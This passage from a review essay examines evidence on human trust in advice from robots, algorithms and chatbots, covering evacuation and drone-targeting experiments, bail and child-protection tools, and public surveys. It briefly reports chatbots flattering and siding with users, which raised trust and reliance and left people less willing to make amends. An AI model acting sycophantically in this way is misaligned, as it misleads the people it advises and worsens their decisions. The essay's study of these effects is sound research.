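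All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) counts 42 volunteers, apparently because it includes some smaller tests in which the robot failed more obviously. In some of these, an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, or the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Even when it pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in. R&D World quotes Robinette as saying only three of the 42 used the marked exit.

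Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. All of them followed it, but with a sample this small, up to a quarter of people could still refuse. Everyone also had a robot to follow, so the experiment can't show whether a human guide or an illuminated arrow would have worked just as well. Humans also give bad instructions in emergencies. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) notes that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people who were evacuating to go back to their desks.

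#### Less forgiving people in a virtual maze

Three members of the same team, Robinette, Howard and Wagner, got a very different result online in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). They asked people to find the exit of a virtual office building, either for a bonus or to survive a simulated emergency. Participants could choose to have a robot guide them. The robot either led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Participants then decided whether to use it again in a second maze.

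Poor guidance reduced self-reported trust by 53%. Trust was also strongly correlated with the decision to use the robot (0.745), unlike in most experiments on moral advice. The wording of the question may explain part of this, because asking participants whether they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to follow it is close to asking about the decision itself.

The people in the maze may have been less forgiving because they had seen the robot fail at the task it was about to repeat, and because they could decide before the clock started. The people in the smoky hallway had only seen the robot struggle to find a meeting room, and they had to act at once. The researchers suggested that, under this pressure, the robot became an authority figure.

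People may also find it hard to stop following a guide once they have started. In pilot tests of the maze, one version of the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

#### Later evacuation experiments

Later results are mixed. *Robot guided emergency evacuation from a simulated space station* reports that all nine participants in a virtual-reality simulation of the International Space Station followed a robot to an escape module. But Wagner found only one evacuation experiment outside his own group that had tested a physical robot with people, and that robot influenced about 12% of them. According to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people in the team's earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

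The most important difference from a real fire may be the lack of a crowd. Each volunteer in the staged fire had no other evacuees to copy, while people in a real fire would usually see which way everyone else was running. The 2016 result shows that people can follow a robot they have reason to doubt, but the 100% figure is a poor forecast of how many would do so in a crowded building. Better evidence has been slow to arrive, partly because it is difficult to design a fake emergency that is convincing, safe and acceptable to an ethics board (Holbrook, 2023).

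### Robots that advise people not to cheat

An evacuation robot gives factual advice about the way out, but robots can also give moral advice. *Robots as Moral Advisors* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot could persuade people to be honest when lying would earn them money. Participants watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, then threw a virtual die on another website and reported the first number. Reporting a one to a five earned them between 10 and 90 cents, and reporting a six earned them nothing. The robot told them that any money they claimed would reduce what the next participant could earn.

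Some participants received no moral advice, and the others heard one of three messages:

| Basis of the advice | What the robot told participants about cheating |
|---|---|
| Rule (deontological ethics) | It is morally wrong |
| Identity (virtue ethics) | It will make you a cheater |
| Role (Confucian ethics) | A good member of this community would not do it at others' expense |

The robot's advice did not reduce dishonesty overall. There was only preliminary evidence that the rule worked better than the other messages, whereas earlier research with human advisors had suggested that the identity message would work better than the rule.

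The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers couldn't see the throws, so they had to infer cheating from the numbers each group reported. The 199 participants were split into four groups of about 50. An honest group would claim about 42 cents per person on average. If one person in ten lied to get 90 cents, the average would rise by about 5 cents, roughly how much the averages of honest groups this size vary by chance.

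The team later repeated the game with 663 people, recorded every throw, and added a human advisor who gave the same advice on video. The role message reduced cheating when the human delivered it, but no message did when the robot delivered it. This is only weak evidence that people listen to a human and ignore a machine. The human's effect was barely significant (p = .047), and with six messages to test, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four. The team also didn't directly compare the human's effect with the robot's.

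The robot's failure fits Leib and colleagues' finding that advice to be honest has little effect when honesty costs money. The best wording may also depend on the request. When a robot asked students to donate lottery tickets, they gave more after role-based advice than after rule-based advice.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) raised the imagined stakes much further in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions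 reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were in fact random. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

| | First experiment (135 people, in a laboratory) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
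| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed, and did much worse than if they had ignored it. Their decisions about the missile changed about as often. They were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests they took the imagined killing seriously.

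It is less clear whether people could tell when the robot was wrong. If it disagreed equally often with right and wrong answers, the figures for the first experiment imply that people changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they could tell to some extent. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% and 62%, which implies that they could not. But Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model indicates that people in both experiments changed right answers less often than wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with the second experiment's figures.

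#### Could participants have known?

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust and suggest that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty, because it disagreed with them half the time. But this disagreement was weak evidence of a fault, because two independent judges who are each right 72% of the time agree on only about 60% of questions, or roughly seven rounds in 12. The random robot agreed in about six, and nobody could reliably notice a difference of one round.

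Participants were also unsure of their first answers, with confidence averaging about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 out of 5 and their own as 2.85. Someone who believed the robot was better had good reason to defer to it, but it was a mistake to believe this without evidence.

People who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more often when it disagreed with them. By contrast, in Agrawal and colleagues' study, trust in an expert's ability did not predict which expert people followed. The link may be stronger when there is a hidden right answer and people are relying on memory, because they can't evaluate the robot's reasons and have little besides its apparent intelligence to judge it by. But participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it intelligent to justify having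 followed it.

The robot identified the targets, and participants decided whether killing enemies was acceptable, so none of this was moral advice in the strict sense. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

#### What a robot's body adds

In the first drone experiment, some participants worked with a life-sized humanoid robot and others with a projection of the same robot on a screen. They rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5), but it did not influence their answers more than the projection did.

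The second experiment compared three virtual robots. Participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that had a camera but no human shape, and 65.1% with a similar machine that displayed its opinions as text. Looking human did not add influence, though being able to talk may have added a little.

Other results also suggest that a body adds little to the advice. In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard found that people mostly understood directions equally well whether the robot was virtual, on a video link or in the room. Users gave Delphi, an AI trained to answer moral questions, high ratings for moral competence both as a humanlike robot and as a web page, although they hesitated to rely on such systems in future.

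A robot's physical presence may matter more when it asks for something odd. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to throw books in the trash at a robot's suggestion if the robot was physically present. However, they note that other studies have not consistently found physical robots more persuasive than virtual ones.

A robot's behavior toward a person may also affect trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants took turns with a robot searching for coded cubes outdoors, then solved puzzles after seeing the robot's recommended answers. The paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests that an attentive robot can keep people's trust despite its errors. This would be similar to a chatbot gaining trust by agreeing with its user.

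Very few experiments directly compare a robot, a program without a body and a human. Kim and colleagues' later experiment included a robot and a human, Holbrook and colleagues compared robots with one another, and the Delphi comparison had no human advisor. Researchers can't combine these results to rank the three kinds of advisor, because the tasks were too different. It is therefore uncertain whether people treat a robot's advice more like a chatbot's or more like a person's.

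### Three months with a robot teammate

Participants in most of these experiments had only just met their advisor. In *Robots in the moral loop*, however, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, to work with either a robot or a human assistant for three months in a course on military strategy. The robot was a Furhat, which has a humanlike head with a projected face. Both kinds of assistant helped with the same tasks in a simulated command centre, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

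At the end of the course, the cadets considered a war dilemma with five options. This let them compromise, unlike the usual sacrificial dilemmas.

| Option | Who would die | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
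| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first answered without advice, and 61% chose one of the three compromises. They then read a recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and answered again. The same assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and they answered a third time. Tossell and colleagues call the first recommendation utilitarian and the second deontological, although they acknowledge that both appealed to outcomes rather than to a principle.

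After the utilitarian advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer (48.8%), as did 10 of the 21 with a human (47.6%). The median answer rose from 2 to 3 in both groups.

#### How equal the two advisors were

The two percentages are almost identical, but the groups were small, so the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points. The experiment could have produced this result even if the robot were much more or much less persuasive than the human.

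Tossell and colleagues planned to test whether the human and robot advisors were equivalent, and decided beforehand to ignore differences of up to 0.75 points on the five-point scale. This margin is wide, since the advice raised the median answer by only one point. If the human had raised cadets' answers by a full point and the robot by just over a quarter of a point, the two would still have counted as equivalent. The paper does not report the results of these tests, only that the difference between the advisors was not significant.

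The study also had no comparison group that answered again without advice, although most of the changes were in the direction the advisor recommended.

Both advisors gave their recommendations in writing, so the comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of the robot's body or manner. The three months the cadets had spent with their assistant could affect the result only through what they remembered and felt about that assistant. Asked to explain an answer, however, one cadet with a human assistant wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the study's name for the assistant.

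#### Doubting the robot and moving anyway

In their explanations, several cadets questioned whether a machine could give moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets with a human assistant could be just as dismissive (one wrote "He's an idiot"), but they criticized the person's judgment without questioning their capacity to have moral views.

The robot still changed as many answers. Landes and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbots, but these cadets had known their advisor for months. The cadets said they were simply following the advice in no more than 8% of their explanations. They usually gave the argument as their own, for example that an option had the fewest deaths. The argument may have convinced them, or they may have accepted the recommendation and then looked for a reason.

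#### Why the second recommendation did better

The utilitarian advice always came first and the deontological advice second. After the second recommendation, 34 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, all toward protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer after the first recommendation, 28 changed it again, compared with only six of the other 32. Some of those 32 could not move further toward protecting civilians because they had already chosen to save them all, but some cadets may also have been more willing than others to change their minds.

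Deontological advice may be more persuasive, as Wolff and the 12-country study found. But people may also give more weight to the last advice they heard, or welcome a reason to return to a view they had been uneasy about leaving. The cadets had also been trained in military ethics, and several pointed out that soldiers, unlike civilians, sign up to take risks. Reversing the order of the advice for half of the cadets could have separated the effect of its content from the effect of coming last.

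Tossell and colleagues call the return toward the original answers a "moral rebound" and suggest that people reassert their own values after an AI has influenced them. However, the cadets moved back only after the advisor had recommended it. No cadet received only the utilitarian advice and then answered again a week later, so the study can't show whether the influence of that advice would have faded on its own.

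The researchers also report that nearly half of the cadets who first changed their answer (14 of 30) ended with a lasting change, which they interpret as blending the advice with their own beliefs. Their other figures suggest a simpler explanation, that one opposing message removed nearly all of the effect of the utilitarian advice. In the whole sample, only one cadet finished with a more utilitarian answer than at the start, while 19 finished with one that was more protective of civilians, so almost all of the 14 must have ended up further from the utilitarian advice than they began.

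Although the relationship in this study was realistic, the decision was imaginary. That may affect what people answer as well as how seriously they answer, since Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) note that abstract dilemmas may prompt more utilitarian reasoning.

Evidence from actual combat is far less clear. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials partly blamed over-reliance on AI for the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. But Palantir, which makes the targeting system involved, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had published no findings by late November. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, and The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

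### Child-protection workers and wrong scores

Public service staff have made many real decisions with advice from software. When someone calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since 2016, a program has used county records to predict the risk to the child and shown the worker a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

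For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

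The hotline workers' decisions are some of the best evidence that people can resist bad advice at work. The decisions were real, nobody had planted the errors, and the workers didn't know that anyone would later check. In the drone experiments, by contrast, people gave up many correct answers to follow random advice. They could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory, whereas the hotline workers had heard the caller's allegations, which the program did not use, and could look at the family's records themselves.

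However, the corrected score is only what the program would have predicted with the right data, and that prediction could also be wrong. Workers may also find faults in the data unusually easy to notice, because the resulting score clashes with the case file. If a program has learned to overrate the risk in a certain kind of family, its score may agree with everything in the file and still be wrong.

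Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, looked for a problem of this second kind. They analysed four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. The workers said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

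The smaller gap shows that the workers were not just approving whatever the program recommended, but it does not prove that their overrides were correct. They could have reduced the gap by ignoring some real risks or by investigating more families unnecessarily, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

In many US courts, judges deciding whether to release someone before trial see a score for the risk that the person will miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed early data from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the court gave the judge the score in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

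A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, whether or not they saw the score.

When judges who saw the score departed from its recommendation, they must therefore have been right more often than wrong. This could reflect well-calibrated trust, but judges who never saw the score did about as well, so those who saw it may have mostly ignored it and decided as they would have anyway.

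*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

Accuracy is hard to measure in these cases because nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released. Both teams had to estimate this, and they studied different courts and algorithms, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, laws that require human oversight of these algorithms usually assume that officials can recognise bad recommendations, and most of the judges in the second study could not.

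Like the hotline workers, the successful judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of it than the less successful ones, who were more likely to overreact to striking events. People have a reason to override a program when they have information it lacks, but a general distrust of programs doesn't help them decide which recommendations to reject.

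## Surveys and the public's use of AI for personal advice

Members of the public choose whether to ask a chatbot for advice, unlike judges and child-protection workers, whose employers provide them with a program's advice. Surveys are the main evidence on how many people ask and how much they say they trust the answers. In most American polls, few people express much trust in AI, but a sizeable minority ask it about their health, money or relationships.

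### Trust in AI in general

In a poll published in March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults how often they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI". 21% said most or almost all of the time, 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. These answers had barely changed in a year, although the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from February 13 to 16, 58% of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all.

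Survey results on trust in AI depend on what people are asked to trust. Someone who worries about what companies do with AI may still believe a chatbot's explanation of a blood test. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on surveys in many countries, reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

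American answers are also a poor guide to the rest of the world. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that the share of people who trust AI exceeds the share who distrust it by about 50 percentage points on average in Africa, South America and Asia, and that distrust is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries.

### Trust in advice on health, money, law and morals

Polls about particular kinds of advice are more useful, and the most detailed are about health. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. It found that 32% turned to AI for health information or advice, including 16% who had used it for mental health in the past year.

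People rate chatbots' health answers as more convenient than accurate. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, described by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated the chatbots as extremely or very accurate, but nearly half called them very convenient. Pew Research Center's *About half of chatbot health users* (2026) reports that about half of those who use chatbots for health find the information really helpful. Readers have trusted accurate and less accurate medical answers almost equally, so people can find an answer helpful without knowing whether it is right.

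Opinions on emotional support are more negative. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. For loneliness, 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt the people who used them and 19% thought they did more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. These questions concern the effect on users in general, so they don't show how much respondents would trust a chatbot with their own problems.

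Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones surveyed 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over about financial advice between March 20 and April 6, 2026. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 20% had recently used AI for financial advice. Fewer than a third had "some" or "a great deal" of confidence in AI advice, compared with 79% for financial advisers. The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It* (2026) adds that only about a third of those who sought financial advice went to a professional, while 73% relied on their own internet research. Trust in an advisor, even a human one, is therefore a poor guide to whether people consult that advisor.

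Opinions of AI in general can also change differently from opinions of its advice. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at giving financial advice fell by six percentage points, and the share who thought so about medical advice fell by five. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, although it had dropped to 31% in between.

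The available figures on law and morals mostly measure use of AI. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) covers people who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. In May 2026, 30% of them said they had used a chatbot to explore how to deal with legal matters, and 26% to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) estimates that such users make up 27% of American adults who use the internet. The two figures are therefore equal to about 8% and 7% of adult internet users, not counting anyone outside this group who asks chatbots the same questions.

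Exploring one's beliefs with a chatbot also differs from asking it what to do. The best international evidence on trust in moral advice is still the 12-country experiment, in which people generally trusted human advisors more than AI.

### Four roles in 35 countries

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 internet-using adults in 35 countries. They distinguish accepting AI from delegating to it, because someone may think an AI is competent and still not want it as a doctor or teacher. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements. The table shows the average share who agreed and the range across countries.

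| Role | What respondents would do | Agreed | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Mental-health advisor | Use a service such as a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health challenge | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Teacher | Let an AI teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Doctor | Let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

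Yankouskaya and colleagues conclude that people are most willing to let AI take on the role of a companion and least willing to let it take on the role of a doctor. The wording of the survey statements may explain some of this ranking. An AI that helps with day-to-day tasks could be little more than a calendar, and the mental health statement covers only minor problems, while the statements about the teacher and the doctor have no such limits. If the researchers had asked about diagnosing a minor rash and talking through a suicidal crisis, people might have been more willing to accept an AI doctor than an AI mental-health advisor.

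Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness. The predicted share who would accept an AI doctor was 30% among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average and 55% among those one standard deviation above. However, the paper labels the top score on the trust scale "completely trust" but also states that higher scores indicate less trust. If the researchers misread the direction of the scale, the relationship would be the reverse of what they report.

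Women were less willing than men to accept AI in each of the four roles, and the gap was largest for the role of doctor (35% compared with 49%). Loneliness made almost no difference to whether people wanted an AI companion, which is less surprising if respondents were thinking of a companion that helps with chores.

Countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for these characteristics. The gap could reflect culture or institutions, but people in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with survey statements. All four statements favoured AI, so a habit of agreeing would look like willingness to delegate to it. The answers date from July and August 2023, when far fewer people had experience with chatbots.

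### Choosing a guide

How often people choose an AI as an advisor also depends on who else is available. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian undergraduates 30 situations in Spanish, some factual, some emotional and some moral. They included finding out what year the light bulb was invented and deciding what to do about wanting revenge. For each situation, the students chose one guide from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest.

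The students chose an adult 35% of the time, the AI 28% and a peer 25%. The AI's share came mostly from nine of the situations, including factual questions, where it received 74% of the choices, which implies only about 8% in the other 21. These students readily used AI for facts but seldom wanted its guidance on personal matters, a difference that the overall average hides.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also used machine learning to predict who would choose the AI. In three situations where most students chose it, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose it. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other people turn to AI instead.

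The evidence for this is weak. Given one student who chose the AI and one who didn't, the models would correctly identify which was which only 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper emphasises average precision, on which the models scored 0.86 to 0.88, but random guessing would also score well because most students chose the AI in these situations.

The students also had to pick one of the five guides. Anyone who wanted to avoid all three people could choose only the AI or a voice assistant, so choosing the AI does not necessarily mean trusting it more. To test deferred trust, researchers could let students ask nobody and see whether those who distrust people still choose the AI.

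### How many people ask for advice

Young people ask AI for advice more often than the American polls of adults suggest. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes online Gallup surveys of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the surveys can't show whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.

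Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports on an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people. Nearly half of young Europeans had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. In the survey, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 49% for a healthcare professional and 37% for a psychologist.

Usage records don't depend on people accurately remembering and reporting what they asked, but even complete records of the conversations would not show what people did afterwards. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites consumer surveys and analyses of usage data suggesting that up to 20% of LLM users regularly ask for personal advice. This is consistent with the 68% of young people who had asked for advice, because the 68% includes people who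 asked only once or whose questions weren't personal.

### Whether people act on personal advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied whether people follow a chatbot's advice. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, who each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a real problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

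Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The chatbot gave more suggestions in the conversations about personal problems, so those participants had more chances to follow at least one. The 16-point difference therefore doesn't show that people are more willing to follow a given piece of advice when it is about a personal problem.

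The experiment also had no human advisor and no group that thought about a problem without advice. Some participants would probably have spoken to their boss or gone to bed earlier anyway. Self-reports may exaggerate the effect further, because people who spent 20 minutes discussing a problem may not want to admit they did nothing about it. In the donation experiment that Cheung reported, where researchers could see how much participants chose to give, neither AI nor human advice had a clear effect.

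#### The content of the advice

The researchers randomly varied three of the chatbot's instructions: whether to be especially careful about safety, whether to give specific or general advice, and whether to use personal information about the participant. Only using personal information made a reliable difference, raising the share of participants who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Commercial chatbots may have much more information about their regular users than this one had about participants, so the effect could be larger in everyday use.

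How often people followed the advice also varied by topic. Those who discussed health followed it more often (73.0%) than those who discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). However, participants chose their own topics, and drinking more water may simply be easier than changing jobs within three weeks.

Participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report following it. Asking about this intention measures something closer to reliance than a general question about trust in AI does, because it concerns a particular recommendation.

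People were also more likely to follow surprising advice, whereas participants in Myers and Everett's experiments trusted advisors less when their advice was surprising. The kind of surprise may explain the difference, since a new idea about how to sleep better is useful, but an unexpected view on killing may make the advisor seem strange. The chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice, but two parts of the sycophancy measure, flattery and validation seeking, did in a later exploratory analysis.

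#### Stakes and severity

Luettgau and colleagues then asked whether people were more cautious when more was at stake. They had an LLM rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each conversation's main recommendation was. These ratings did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high.

The severity of the problem mattered somewhat more. People were most likely to follow advice on problems of intermediate severity. Those who rated their problem as very severe were the least likely, but 62% of them reported following the advice.

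The evidence does not firmly support the researchers' conclusion that people do not adjust their reliance to the stakes. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less at higher stakes, and its margin of error only just included zero. Very few conversations fell into the highest-stakes category. Participants had also seen warnings to treat the advice with caution, and most of their problems were fairly minor, so the results may not apply to someone deciding about a parent's ventilator.

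People who follow high-stakes advice as often as low-stakes advice are not necessarily overrelying on it, because equally sound advice can deserve equal trust. High-stakes advice is still worth checking more carefully, since a mistake would do more harm.

This experiment could hardly have detected overreliance, because participants almost never received bad advice. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, and a later review judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. *Tailored to you* (2026) contrasts the high rate at which participants followed the advice with Landes and colleagues' finding that people resisted badly justified moral advice. People may follow most chatbot advice because most of it seems sensible.

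#### Well-being

In the long run, the advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, participants who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the usual clinical threshold, so the personal conversations did not seem to increase this risk.

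People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about a hobby. Following advice may be good for people whatever the topic, or people who are ready to make changes may be more likely to follow advice and to feel better. The experiment can't show whether talking to the chatbot was better than not talking to it, because every participant talked to it.

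### Why low trust and heavy use can coexist

Low trust and heavy use may not conflict, because polls usually report them separately. In the Gallup and Edward Jones survey, about 20% of respondents had used AI for financial advice and nearly 30% had at least some confidence in it. It is therefore possible that every user had some confidence in it and that all the distrust came from people who had not used it.

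For AI in general, this explanation isn't enough. In the YouGov poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% did not trust it much or at all. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% had used AI and also distrusted it. They may not have asked it for advice, though, since using AI could mean making a single picture.

Young Americans show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that young adults are more likely than older adults to get emotional support from chatbots. Yet in Pew's June survey, 49% of them said chatbots do more harm than good to lonely people, the highest share of any age group. The users and the critics may be different people, or some users may think chatbots help them but harm others.

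People can also use AI for one task while distrusting it for another. Someone who told Quinnipiac that AI can be trusted "only some of the time" may use it every day for recipes and never for drug doses. Given how often chatbots make mistakes, that answer may be the most accurate of the poll's options. People can also check what AI tells them, but in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults in July and August, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

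Convenience and cost matter too. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 American adults. Among those who had recently used AI for health information, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. These people might still trust a doctor far more than a chatbot. However, The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, while about three in ten had sought it from AI.

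None of these usage figures measures reliance. If the daughter asked a chatbot about her father's ventilator, a poll would count her as someone who uses AI for health advice, whether she then did what the doctor recommended or followed the chatbot against the doctor's advice. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need her answers before and after the chatbot's advice, as in a judge-advisor experiment.

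## What the evidence implies for putting AI advisors to use

People already take questions like the daughter's to chatbots, and courts, hospitals and child-protection offices use software that recommends decisions. Designers and regulators have to choose rules for these advisors now, although much of the evidence is uncertain. Five proposals come up often, and each depends on assumptions about how people trust and follow advice.

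### Giving the kind of advice people trust

A company that wants people to use its moral advisor could build it to give the advice they trust most. This makes sense if people trust some kinds of advice more than others, trust makes them use the advisor, and using it improves their decisions.

There is good evidence that people trust some advice more than other advice. British participants put more trust in advisors who refused to endorse killing and, above all, in advisors who agreed with them. The evidence linking trust to use is weaker. Trust ratings do little to predict whether advice will change people's judgment once they have read it, though they may matter more when people decide whom to ask. None of the experiments shows that trusted advice leads to better decisions. The work on sycophancy suggests it can lead to worse ones, since people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side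 and then became less willing to make amends.

The proposal could therefore win acceptance for an advisor without improving its advice. It would also favour one ethical theory. Myers and Everett point out that developers have to pick an ethical framework to measure an advisor against, and that in some dilemmas the frameworks recommend incompatible actions. A company that used trust ratings to pick the framework would get an advisor that refuses to harm individuals for the greater good. That might be the right view, but most people's distrust of utilitarians doesn't show that utilitarianism is false.

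The company could avoid choosing a theory by having the advisor apply the user's own principles, as the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed in 2018. Myers and Everett doubt that developers would, or even should, build advisors this way. A personalised advisor could also become sycophantic. If the daughter enters her principles after she has half decided about the ventilator, the advisor may only repeat the decision she was leaning towards and make her more confident in it.

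A more modest version of the proposal survives the objection. Some features that raise trust are also signs of good advice, and developers can pursue those without taking sides between moral theories. For example, participants trusted an advisor less when it changed its answer for a morally irrelevant reason, and developers can test for that fault. Expressing difficulty with a decision made human utilitarians seem more moral, but a chatbot that claimed to have agonised over a recommendation might mislead its users.

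### Telling people that the advice comes from an AI

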